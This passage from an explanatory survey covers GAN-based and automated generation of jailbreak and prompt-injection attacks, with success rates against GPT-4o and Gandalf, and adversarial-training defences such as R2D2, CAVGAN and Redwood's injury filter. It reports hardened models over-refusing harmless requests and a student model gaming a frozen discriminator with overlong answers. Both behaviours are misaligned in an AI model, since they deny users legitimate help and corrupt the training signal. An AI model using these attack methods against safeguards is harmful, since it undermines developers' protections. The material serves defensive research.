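Caccia and colleagues' comparison left out RelGAN, which may be the best counterexample from that period. RelGAN's highest BLEU score for five-word sequences on the news sentences was 0.319, about the same as the 0.32 that the maximum-likelihood model reached at temperature 0.8. The comparison is rough, because the two papers may have prepared the data differently, but it makes RelGAN's lead over its own baseline look less impressive.

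One argument for text GANs was that they would fix exposure bias. A maximum-likelihood model learns to continue real text, but in use it continues its own output, where early mistakes can lead to more. A GAN trains on its own output from the start. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias is less harmful than the difficulty of training a GAN on tokens.

### ScratchGAN narrows the gap

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues then trained a text GAN, called ScratchGAN, without any maximum-likelihood training. Most of their changes were meant to reduce the noise. Their discriminator scores each token given the ones before it, so the generator gets feedback throughout the sentence without rollouts. They also averaged each update over a large batch of sentences, which helped more than any other change, and subtracted a running average from the rewards.

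The three-token example shows why subtracting an average helps. If training subtracts the expected score of 0.40 from each reward, the standard deviation of the estimates for C falls from about 0.31 to 0.15. Picking either A or C now lowers A and raises C, and picking B changes nothing.

ScratchGAN was unusually stable for a GAN, with no mode collapse in 50 repeated runs. It did slightly better than a maximum-likelihood model on a measure that compares the embeddings of real and generated sentences. It was much worse at predicting real news text, with a perplexity of 154 against the maximum-likelihood model's 42, where lower is better and random guessing gives 5,725. Perplexity favours the maximum-likelihood model, which is trained to minimise it, but another test also indicated that the GAN's text was less varied. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues judged that ScratchGAN gives up some local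 consistency, such as grammar, for slightly better overall meaning. The two methods performed roughly equally overall, but the comparison used small networks that wrote one sentence at a time.

### Language GANs in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still use the original objective. *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) pairs it with the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Other recent work keeps the two competing roles but moves away from the older text GANs. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses one language model as both generator and discriminator, and notes that early text GANs generally underperformed maximum likelihood. In *RADAR* (2026), a system for detecting machine-written fake news, the detector gives the generator written feedback instead of a numerical reward.

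The best recent evidence for GAN-style training on text comes from Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025). *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* trains a small open model, the student, to imitate GPT-5-Chat using its answers, without access to its token probabilities. The student acts as the generator, and a discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from GPT-5-Chat's. The discriminator's score is the reward for reinforcement learning, much as in SeqGAN.

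A GAN-style student with 14 billion parameters scored 52.1 when GPT-4o graded its answers. The same model scored 50.6 after ordinary training on GPT-5-Chat's answers, and GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. Human annotators also preferred the GAN-style students in most comparisons. But the discriminator had to keep learning. When Chi and colleagues froze it, the student started to exploit it after about 300 steps by writing extremely long answers.

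So GAN-style training can now improve text, at least when it starts from a language model that already writes well. Even then, Chi and colleagues first trained both the generator and the discriminator on GPT-5-Chat's answers. When they skipped this step for the discriminator, a 7-billion-parameter generator did slightly worse than a model trained only to imitate those answers.

This success may not carry over to writing attacks. In a toy version of the experiment, the GAN-style student concentrated on some of the outputs it was supposed to imitate, while ordinary training pushed the student to cover them all. Chi and colleagues consider this concentration an advantage. It probably is for a chatbot, since a user wants one good answer, but a developer hardening a model needs many different attacks.

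### Resemblance is the wrong goal

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity and perfect training, a GAN's generator reproduces the distribution of its training data exactly, and the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every input. That is a good goal for making realistic images, but a strange one for finding attacks.

A developer might have 1,000 old jailbreaks, of which 30 still work on the target model. A GAN that reproduced this collection perfectly would write a working attack 3% of the time. Picking prompts from the collection at random would give the same rate without any training. If an update to the target model then blocked 20 of the 30, the generator's score from the discriminator wouldn't change.

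The obvious fix is to add a reward for success, as AdvGAN does for images:

$$R(x)=D(x)+\lambda\,S(x)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the discriminator's score for a prompt, $S(x)$ measures whether the prompt makes the target misbehave, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to success. For text, this turns the system into a reinforcement-learning attacker with a discriminator attached. The discriminator then serves only to keep the prompts natural, which AdvPrompter did using an ordinary language model's probabilities.

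The discriminator could even discourage the generator from producing the attacks a developer is least likely to know about, because an attack unlike anything in the collection would get a low score for resemblance however well it worked. Keeping the discriminator may still make sense when the collection is recent and the developer mainly cares about what people are trying now.

Defenders of GANs can reply that no real generator reaches the theoretical optimum, and that an imperfect one may recombine pieces of its training text in useful new ways. There is some evidence for this. ScratchGAN's sentences shared fewer long word sequences with the training text than real sentences from outside the training set did, though they weren't always grammatical or coherent. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Attacks with LSTM-Based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025), which trained SeqGAN and RelGAN on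 existing attack prompts, argues that coherence matters less when a prompt is meant to disrupt a model.

It is reasonable to hope for new combinations of words, but they don't require a GAN. Caccia and colleagues' maximum-likelihood model also wrote phrases that were not in its training data, such as "post Brexit strategy".

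## How well do GANs imitate attacks on language models?

GANs can learn to write recognisable attack prompts, but in the most direct published test, the better of two GANs produced prompts that worked less than half as often as human-written ones. Rashid, Bollis and colleagues ran this test in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Attacks with LSTM-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*. They worried mainly that attackers could mass-produce prompts with GANs small enough to train on modest hardware. The results also give developers some idea of how useful a GAN would be as a source of training data.

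### The Mosscap experiment

The prompts came from Mosscap, a version of the Gandalf password game made for the 2023 hacker conference DEF CON 31. Lakera, the company behind both games, published 278,945 messages from it. Rashid and colleagues removed near-duplicates and any message shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 150, which left 52,316 for training and 15,732 for testing. They counted two messages as near-duplicates only if their embeddings were extremely similar, so many remaining prompts began alike and differed slightly at the end. A stricter filter would have left fewer than 40,000 in total.

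The study used three generators trained on attack prompts: SeqGAN, RelGAN and a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Llama could already write well, so it needed only three passes through the data, while the GANs had to learn English from the prompts. SeqGAN had 120 passes of maximum-likelihood training followed by 200 of adversarial training, and RelGAN had 150 followed by 2,000 or 3,000 (the paper gives both figures). Each generator then wrote 5,000 new prompts. SeqGAN's settings limited each prompt to 20 tokens, while RelGAN could write up to 150.

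The study has no results for the two GAN generators after maximum-likelihood training but before the adversarial phase, so readers can't tell whether that phase made the prompts better or worse. The comparison with Llama doesn't resolve this either, because Llama is a much larger model and was trained on far more text.

### Success against GPT-4o

For the first test, the researchers told GPT-4o to protect a password and tried 200 randomly chosen prompts from each source. They counted an attempt as successful if the reply revealed anything about the password, including a clue or some of its letters. They also had GPT-4o grade the prompt's grammar, spelling and clarity in the same request, so the success rates may differ from those in an ordinary conversation.

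They also ran the prompts through PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta that labels a message as a jailbreak, an injection or harmless.

| Source of prompts | Success rate per prompt against GPT-4o | 95% confidence interval | Flagged by PromptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | Just over 20% | About 15% to 26% | 99.16% |
| Llama | 18% | 13% to 24% | 93.75% |
| RelGAN | 9% | 6% to 14% | 99.19% |
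| SeqGAN | Below 5% | Upper end about 8% or less | 99.57% |

The confidence intervals, calculated here with Wilson's method, give the range of true success rates that fit each result reasonably well. The intervals for Llama and the human players mostly overlap, so the test is not good evidence that either is better. RelGAN did clearly worse than Llama, by 9 percentage points, with an interval of about 2 to 16. RelGAN's lead over SeqGAN is less certain.

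Even a perfect imitation would only have worked as well as the human prompts, and RelGAN fell well short of that. At RelGAN's 9% success rate, about 450 of its 5,000 prompts would work on GPT-4o, while more than 3,100 of the 15,732 human prompts set aside for testing would.

### The Gandalf results are too small to rank the generators

The researchers tried 50 prompts from each source on seven levels of the game Gandalf and judged the replies by hand. The first level has no protection, and later ones add defences such as filtering the reply or blocking certain words in the prompt. Overall, Llama's prompts did slightly better than RelGAN's, which did better than SeqGAN's. Llama's prompts also beat the human ones on four of the seven levels. From Level 3 onwards, success rates were around 10% for every source.

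Five successes out of 50 is a rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. If one source had five successes, another would need about 14 for a standard significance test to distinguish them. Most differences between sources at the harder levels are probably too small to mean much.

RelGAN had the best result at Level 4, where a GPT model checks the prompt and the reply and censors any that would reveal the password. Rashid and colleagues suggest that GAN prompts may exploit a weakness in this type of defence, but the result could be due to chance. If all four sources were equally good and the seven levels were independent, any given source would win at least one level about 87% of the time, ignoring ties. This figure is rough because the researchers used the same prompts at each level, so the levels weren't fully independent. Testing a few hundred more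 RelGAN prompts at Level 4 would have been a better way to check for a weakness, and the researchers had already generated thousands.

### Do GANs add cheap variety?

Rashid and colleagues argue that GANs are a threat because they are cheap to train and produce attacks unlike those from other sources. They did not report the training time or cost of any of the generators. They trained all three on the same type of computing cluster, whose graphics processors have 32 GB of memory. The researchers are probably right that a GAN needs less hardware than Llama, but Llama doesn't need much either. They compressed it to four bits per parameter, so a billion parameters take up about half a gigabyte. Training needs more memory than that, but an attacker who can afford a graphics processor for RelGAN could probably fine-tune a small language model too.

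The evidence on variety is mixed, but most of it is unfavorable to RelGAN. The researchers measured how similar each prompt was to human prompts and to others from the same generator. They used BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares embeddings and so depends more on meaning.

| Similarity score | RelGAN | Llama | SeqGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the closest human prompt, BLEU | 90.40 | 87.83 | 82.23 |
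| To the closest human prompt, BERTScore | 61.66 | 47.40 | 38.26 |
| To other prompts from the same generator, BLEU | 97.69 | 95.69 | 92.41 |
| To other prompts from the same generator, BERTScore | 25.33 | 4.82 | 1.23 |

RelGAN's prompts were the most like human prompts, but also the most like each other by both BLEU and BERTScore. The BLEU scores in the third row are best used only for ranking. The published formula averages over pairs of prompts, so scores above 92 would mean that nearly all the prompts were close copies, which the BERTScore results contradict. SeqGAN's prompts look the most varied, but the researchers suggest that this may be because it often wrote incoherent text. *A Novel Black-Box Evaluation Method for Large Language Models* deliberately uses such incoherence, training a version of SeqGAN until it collapses into junk text and testing language models with the output.

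Even so, Rashid and colleagues describe RelGAN's prompts as more diverse than Llama's, partly because they had a higher ratio of different words to total words (83% against 80%). A ratio that high would be practically impossible across 5,000 prompts on one subject, so the researchers presumably calculated it within each prompt and took the average. A generator that wrote the same prompt 5,000 times could then score 100% if that prompt never repeated a word.

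Their other evidence is a two-dimensional map of the prompts' embeddings, which they interpret in two ways. In the results section, they infer that the generators invented new attacks because generated prompts occupy areas of the map with no human prompts. In the discussion, they use the same map to argue that GAN prompts are mostly similar to human ones, which would explain why PromptGuard caught nearly all of both. The second interpretation fits the similarity scores better. They conclude that GANs are weak at producing messages that differ much from their training data.

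RelGAN could still be useful alongside Llama if it found attacks that Llama missed. The two generators' prompts form separate clusters on the map, but the study doesn't count the prompts that succeeded in ways the other sources' prompts did not. That count would matter more to a developer than either generator's average.

PromptGuard missed about 6% of Llama's prompts, compared with less than 1% from each of the other sources. This may overstate Llama's advantage, because the researchers did not check whether the missed prompts worked as attacks. One of Llama's three published samples reads like advice on changing a password, which a classifier could reasonably call harmless. The researchers also did not test how often PromptGuard flags ordinary messages.

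They suggest that chatbots could defend against GANs by checking the language quality of incoming messages. This might work on SeqGAN, whose grammar was especially poor, but plenty of honest users also make spelling and grammar mistakes, so a developer would have to measure how many of them the filter blocked.

### Training on imitated attacks

Rashid and colleagues measured how well the attacks worked but did not train a defence on them. No published experiment appears to have used GAN-written prompts to harden a chat model. The closest is probably *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023), which compared several sources of training examples, including a GAN, for hardening a text classifier.

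The classifier, BERT-Large, read a passage and a claim and decided whether the passage supported the claim, contradicted it or left the question open. Crowd workers had written claims to fool it, in a first round of attacks. In two later rounds, they wrote claims to fool stronger models that had trained on earlier attacks. Sinha and colleagues used only the first round to generate new examples, then measured accuracy on all three:

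| Added to training, besides the human attacks from round 1 | Round 1 accuracy | Round 2 accuracy | Round 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Text from CT-GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Word substitutions by TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| T5 imitating ordinary examples | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| T5 imitating human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| T5 imitating human attacks, steered towards the correct label | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

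Training on text from CT-GAN, a GAN adapted to write a claim for a given passage, made the classifier much worse on round 1 and slightly worse on round 2. Sinha and colleagues got much better results by fine-tuning T5, a language model about as capable as BERT-Large, to imitate the human attacks. Training on T5's text raised the classifier's accuracy by about 7 to 11 percentage points on the two later rounds, whose attacks neither T5 nor the classifier had seen. T5 did not help in this way when it imitated ordinary examples, so the improvement depended on learning from human attacks.

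This is good evidence that imitation can help harden a model. It doesn't show that every GAN would do as badly as CT-GAN, since this was one system on one task. Sinha and colleagues group CT-GAN with methods that make random changes without learning the distribution of human attacks. This grouping is odd because GANs are designed to learn a distribution, but it may fairly describe how CT-GAN performed.

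The steered version of T5 mostly recombined phrases from attacks it had seen. In one example, it started with a claim that the population of Nassau County had increased between 2010 and 2016 and a claim that the Crystal Mountain Resort was a tourist destination. T5 combined them into the claim that Crystal Mountain's population had increased over those years. New combinations of old material can therefore help in training, even when they don't come from a GAN.

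Many of the original human attacks also still worked. Even after training on the first round, the classifier got 56% of that round's test attacks wrong, and 87% to 88% of the correctly labeled imitations fooled it. A developer whose old jailbreaks mostly no longer work would gain much less from imitating them.

Neither success rate nor resemblance to human attacks reliably predicted which examples were useful for training. TextFooler's examples had the highest success rate, fooling the same classifier 98% of the time, but training on them lowered accuracy on rounds 1 and 2. They also resembled the second-round human attacks more closely than the unsteered T5 examples did, yet training on the T5 examples helped. Fixing the failures that one attack exposes may do little to protect a model against later attacks.

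The method needed a fair number of human attacks to start from. When Sinha and colleagues gave the unsteered generator only 500, accuracy on the second round was 30.8%, slightly below the 32.5% achieved without generated examples. Accuracy was 36.5% with 1,024 human attacks and 39.1% with all of the roughly 16,900 available.

The improvement was smaller on a second task, hate speech detection. The researchers measured how reliably the classifier ranked a hateful message above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The steered method raised this score from 0.77 to 0.79 on the last round of attacks. On the claims task, training on imitations also reduced accuracy on ordinary examples. The improvements were measured on later attacks that were fixed in advance, and nobody tried to write new ones against the hardened classifiers.

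### Other uses of the GAN idea

Several other papers describe GANs or GAN-like systems for defence, but their methods are quite different. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine a GAN with a language model to improve the detection of SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a program's input. This is a different problem from prompt injection, despite the similar name. *AEGIS* (2025) does address prompt injection, with a "GAN-inspired" process that revises attack prompts and defence prompts in turn. It updates the prompts using written feedback instead of the gradients that train an ordinary GAN.

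Zhao and Mao (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, use a generator to make text classifiers more robust. The generator and the classifier share embeddings, so the generator can use the classifier's gradients when choosing tokens to replace. The classifier then trains on the altered text and also learns to detect which tokens have changed. Detection gives it feedback on every token, in addition to the feedback an ordinary label gives on the text as a whole.

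Zhao and Mao's generator is guided by the model under attack, unlike the generator in an ordinary GAN. They report that their classifier's average accuracy was 10% higher than ChatGPT's across five datasets from AdvGLUE, a collection of texts altered to mislead classifiers. That is a strong result for the time, but comparing a specialised classifier with a general chatbot doesn't show how much the generator contributed. The method also hardens models that choose a label, whereas a chat model has to write a safe reply.

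*CAVGAN* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applies the GAN idea directly to chat models, but its generator changes the target's internal activations, the numbers the target computes while processing a prompt, instead of writing prompts. The generator learns changes that make a harmful request look harmless, while the discriminator learns to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, including those the generator has disguised. Because these changes are continuous, the generator avoids the problem of choosing tokens.

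For defence, Li and colleagues use only the discriminator. It inspects the target's activations for each request, and if the request looks harmful, the target answers again with a safety reminder added to the prompt. The target's own parameters never change, so this is closer to a filter than to adversarial training. They tested it on jailbreaks from a benchmark called SafeEdit and on harmless requests from another dataset:

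| Target model | Jailbreaks resisted, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.1% → 91.1% | 98.0% → 91.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 11.3% → 77.2% | 99.6% → 93.6% |
| Mistral-8B | 18.6% → 76.4% | 99.6% → 91.1% |

CAVGAN resisted 81.6% of the jailbreaks on average. The abstract's figure of 84.17% is the average for Qwen and Llama alone. RA-LLM, the stronger of the two existing defences compared, resisted between 71% and 79% of the jailbreaks and answered fewer harmless requests than CAVGAN on every model.

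With Li and colleagues' defence, the share of harmless requests that went unanswered rose from 2% or less to between 6% and 9%. Many users would notice that increase, although Li and colleagues say the defence does not harm the models' normal abilities.

The adversarial game may not be why this defence works. Li and colleagues start from earlier evidence that a simple classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones using a model's activations. They did not compare their defence with such a classifier trained without the generator, so the GAN's contribution is unknown here too.

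## How does a model learn from written attacks?

A written attack, or discrete attack, consists of real tokens that a user could type. Training on such attacks alternates between attacking the model and repairing it, as in the min-max formula. This protects the model well against the kind of attack in the training data, but less well against other kinds.

### One round of training

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, used a simple version of the loop on five open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each round went like this:

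1. Take eight harmful requests from a standard collection.
2. For each request, run GCG, the token search guided by gradients, to find an ending that makes the current model likely to comply.
3. Pair each attack with a safe reply, in this case one of four stock refusals.
4. Add 56 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.
5. Update the model on all 64 examples.
6. Return to step 1 and attack the updated model.

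After 125 rounds, a model had trained on 1,000 attacks. Each update lowered this loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,s)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid u)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $s$ is the ending the search found, $r$ is the refusal, $u$ is an ordinary instruction, and $y$ is its helpful answer. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more probable, and the second falls as the helpful answer becomes more probable. Fu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which gave ordinary instructions 80% of the weight. Without the second term, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

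### What the update needs as a target

This loop uses supervised fine-tuning, which needs a written reply for every attack. Stock refusals are easy to write, but they teach the model to refuse in a few fixed phrases, and they are the wrong reply to a prompt injection. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variation whose training text starts with a harmful reply and then switches to a refusal, which teaches the model to stop even after it has begun to comply.

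Preference training needs two replies to the same prompt, one better than the other. A successful attack supplies the worse one for free. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), lowers this loss:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The better reply is $y^+$, the worse one is $y^-$, and $p_0$ is the model before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities. When training starts, the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, making the refusal ten times as probable and the harmful reply a tenth as probable lowers the loss to about 0.49.

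In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies and a judge scores them, so nobody has to write a reply for it to learn from. In Freeman and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, for example, checking the sum was enough. This suits tasks with many acceptable answers, but the model also learns from the judge's mistakes. Another problem is that if an attack works nearly every time, the model will rarely produce a safe reply to reward.

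### Fresh attacks and harmless lookalikes

An attack quickly stops being useful for training. Once the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.99, the loss on that attack is only about 0.01, so further training on it changes the model very little, even if the attack would still work with a slightly different ending. Each round therefore needs a new search for attacks.

The choice of harmless examples matters too. In Fu and colleagues' data, the attacks ended in text chosen by a search program and the ordinary instructions did not. A model could do well on this data by learning to refuse anything with a strange ending. It could also learn to refuse any prompt that contains alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Including harmless prompts that look like attacks, paired with helpful answers, penalizes these shortcuts during training.

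Researchers now have large collections of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) took 1,000 from one of them, OR-Bench. The paper grades defences by averaging a safety score and an over-refusal score, where lower is better. If both scores are failure rates, a model that complies with 2% of attacks and refuses 40% of harmless prompts gets 21, while one that complies with 12% of attacks and refuses 10% of harmless prompts gets 11. Whether the second model is better depends on how dangerous those 12% are, so the two scores are more useful separately.

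### Redwood's injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a failure so rare that it might never happen in use. They chose a modest task, in which a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth without introducing any injury to a character.

The researchers left the story generator unchanged and adversarially trained a separate classifier that checked its output. If the classifier gave a sentence too high an injury score, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. The classifier therefore learned from examples that people had labelled "injurious" or "not injurious".

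After training a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts, Ziegler and colleagues added three rounds of attacks:

- Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier missed, which gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased these stories, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. This added 12,514 examples.
- Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score. This added 4,904 examples.

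For the comparison, they removed one ordinary excerpt for every attack they added, so a later classifier couldn't do better just by having more data.

| Measure | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
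| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Readers' preference for filtered over unfiltered text (50% means no difference) | 49.3% | 49.4% |

The third row is a good reason to test classifiers with attackers. Both classifiers missed two injuries in about 100,000 new excerpts, so a test on ordinary text would have shown no benefit from adversarial training. But people looking for failures needed about twice as long to find one after adversarial training. The estimate for people working without the tool is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes for the hardened classifier.

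Adversarial training didn't increase the share of harmless sentences the classifier rejected, which was a quarter both before and after. One possible reason is that many examples from the attack rounds were harmless. Labellers judged only 46% of the contractors' first batch and 21% of the paraphrases to be injurious, so the classifier also trained on thousands of correctly labelled harmless sentences that were close to injurious ones. Rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences is workable for a story generator, which can try again, and readers saw no loss of quality, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be close to unusable.

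The hardened classifier resisted most attacks written for its predecessors. Attacks written for the hardened classifier also worked on the earlier ones, which suggests that training fixed some weaknesses without introducing many new ones. The failures that contractors still found were usually milder, such as an implied death instead of a lost hand. This was partly due to the contractors, since the researchers found failures with direct injuries using the same tool.

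Twenty-six minutes to find each failure is not much for a project aiming at near-perfect reliability. Ziegler and colleagues also tried unsuccessfully to fine-tune a language model to write the attacks, and recommended more work on automated attackers.

### R2D2: a pool of attacks that changes with the model

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench in 2024, trains a model on attacks from GCG, an automated attacker. GCG's search is slow, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacks and continues improving them during training.

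For each update, the program picked eight attacks from the pool and ran five more steps of GCG on each against the current model. The model then trained on the improved attacks, which went back into the pool. Every 50 updates, the program reset 20% of the pool to keep it varied. Over 500 updates, the run used 4,000 refreshed attacks. Generating that many from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about 1,300 hours on one A100, a high-end graphics processor. The whole run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 hours of processor time.

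R2D2 combines three losses. The "toward" loss raises the probability of a fixed refusal, the "away" loss lowers the probability of the harmful reply that GCG targeted, and the third loss trains the model on ordinary conversations. The "away" loss is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the harmful reply. It is about 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9 and about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.1, so it has a strong effect only while the attack is working.

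Mazeika and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a model without chat training, and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base. The success rates below are shares of attack attempts on requests set aside for testing:

| Attack | Zephyr | Zephyr with R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, just the harmful request | 67.8% | 15.0% | 0.6% |
| GCG | 69.4% | 6.3% | 31.9% |
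| AutoDAN | 75.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.5% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| PAIR | 59.1% | 47.8% | 9.4% |
| TAP | 67.8% | 61.9% | 9.1% |

R2D2 protected against GCG better than any other model in the comparison, but it did little against PAIR and TAP, which use ordinary language. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need different kinds of attack. The losses may also be part of the reason, because they lower the probability of one particular harmful reply, while PAIR and TAP can succeed with any reply that the judge classifies as harmful.

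As the first row shows, Zephyr complied with about two thirds of harmful requests without any attack, so some of R2D2's benefit probably came from teaching the model to refuse at all. Training the same model to refuse plain harmful requests would have been a useful control. Llama 2 7B Chat, which had a much larger amount of ordinary safety training, was far more resistant to PAIR and TAP than the R2D2 model, though weaker against GCG.

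R2D2 also protected against some types of request better than others. The hardened model complied with 1.3% of short, self-contained requests with no attack added, but with 50.6% of requests that came with a supporting text, such as a passage to rewrite misleadingly.

On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, the model hardened with R2D2 scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that R2D2 preserves general performance. But the drop isn't trivial, and the two models had different chat training, so the comparison doesn't isolate R2D2's effect. Over-refusal was a bigger problem, as the R2D2 model often refused the innocent requests that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote.

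A 2026 review, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, still presents HarmBench and R2D2 as a way to develop attacks and defences together. However, there are faster practical defences than R2D2, such as continuous adversarial training, which avoids the token search by changing embeddings. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* uses four training methods for comparison, including continuous adversarial training but not R2D2. Since R2D2, Google has used written attacks to fine-tune Gemini against prompt injection.

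### Can short attacks protect against long ones?

Another way to save time is to train on shorter attacks. A longer ending gives GCG more tokens to change, which makes the attack stronger but the search slower. Fu and colleagues argue that training on endings whose length is on the order of $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to resist endings of length $M$.

The proof applies to a single-layer transformer, a much simpler system than a chatbot. The transformer uses a linear form of attention, the mechanism that combines information from different parts of the input. It receives $N$ worked examples from a linear regression problem, each with $d$ numbers and the correct answer, and has to predict the answer for a new case. To make the prediction as wrong as possible, the attacker adds $M$ more examples at the end and can shift the numbers in each by a limited amount. The added examples stand in for the tokens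 of an adversarial ending.

If the system trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ added examples and then faces $M_{\text{test}}$, its expected error under the worst attack is at most

$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most some constant times". Only the last term depends on the length of the attack. Making the attack four times as long multiplies $M_{\text{test}}^2$ by 16, and doubling the training length multiplies $M_{\text{train}}^4$ by 16, so the two cancel out when the training length grows with the square root of the attack length.

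The proof assumes that the system starts from a particular arrangement of parameters and trains for an unlimited time. Training minimises an upper limit on the worst-case error, because the error itself was too hard to analyse. The proof also assumes that the permitted shift grows with $\sqrt{d}$ and that neither attack length exceeds a constant multiple of $N$.

The result gives the rate at which the required training length grows with the length of the attack, but not the required length itself. "On the order of $\sqrt{M}$" means $c\sqrt{M}$ for some constant $c$, which nobody has worked out for a real model. For an attack of 100 tokens, $c=1$ gives a training length of 10, $c=5$ gives 50, and $c=12$ gives 120, which is longer than the attack. The result therefore doesn't show that training on 10 tokens protects against attacks of 100.

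The factor $N^2$ also restricts the square-root rule to comparing attacks of different lengths on a prompt of fixed length. If the assumptions require the prompt to grow in proportion to the attack, the training length must also grow in proportion to the attack to keep the last term constant. That would remove the saving, although the bound may be too pessimistic.

Fu and colleagues trained each of the five chat models on endings of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens, then attacked them with endings of 5 to 120 tokens. They counted an attack as successful if any of ten replies was harmful. Training on 20-token endings lowered the success rate of every ending-based attack they tried by at least 30%. Against Mistral-7B trained this way, GCG succeeded on 6% to 11% of requests, with no clear increase as the endings grew from 5 to 120 tokens.

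This is good evidence that short attacks can protect against longer ones of the same kind, but weaker evidence for the square root. Fu and colleagues found that GCG's success rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. But success would probably also correlate with other ratios that rise with the attack length and fall with the training length, such as $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$. Each correlation also uses 48 points from only six trained versions of a model, so the points aren't independent and the reported significance is too strong. For attacks other than GCG, the correlation was sometimes absent, in some cases because training had already reduced their success to nearly zero.

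Training on longer endings did not help much against attacks of a different form. These are the results for Vicuna-7B, with PAIR's success rate per request:

| Length of training endings | Training time | PAIR success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 84% |
| 5 tokens | 10.2 hours | 53% |
| 10 tokens | 11.3 hours | 48% |
| 20 tokens | 13.8 hours | 42% |
| 30 tokens | 16.0 hours | 50% |
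| 40 tokens | 18.2 hours | 44% |
| 50 tokens | 20.4 hours | 55% |

Training on even the shortest endings greatly reduced PAIR's success rate, and longer ones made no consistent further difference. With only 100 test requests, the variation between 42% and 55% could easily be chance. Another attack, DeepInception, uses a fixed role-play prompt, and training on 20-token endings cut its success rate on Vicuna-7B from 76% to zero. Training on 20-token endings took about a third less time than training on 50-token endings.

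This training made the models somewhat less useful. Fu and colleagues had another model compare the hardened models' answers with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and the hardened models still won about half the time or more. Davinci003 is a weak baseline for models released as late as 2024, so the drop from each model's score before the training is more informative. Fu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal separately. The comparison used ordinary instructions, so it would probably miss a model that had learned to refuse harmless requests with odd endings.

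## Can a model be trained on attacks that are not text?

A model can be trained on attacks that are not text, and some of the protection carries over to text attacks. Continuous adversarial training changes the embeddings of a harmful request and teaches the model to refuse the changed version. This takes much less computation than searching for adversarial tokens. The resulting models resist optimised gibberish better than reworded requests, and many also refuse harmless requests too often.

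### Following the gradient

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method CAT. One round goes like this:

1. Take a harmful request, a harmful reply to it and a fixed refusal.
2. Calculate how a small change to each number in the request's embeddings would affect the probability of the harmful reply.
3. Move the embeddings slightly in the direction that raises this probability, and scale the change back if it exceeds a set limit.
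4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the embeddings have moved ten times.
5. Hold the changed embeddings fixed and update the model to make the refusal more probable and the harmful reply less probable.

The update lowers this loss:

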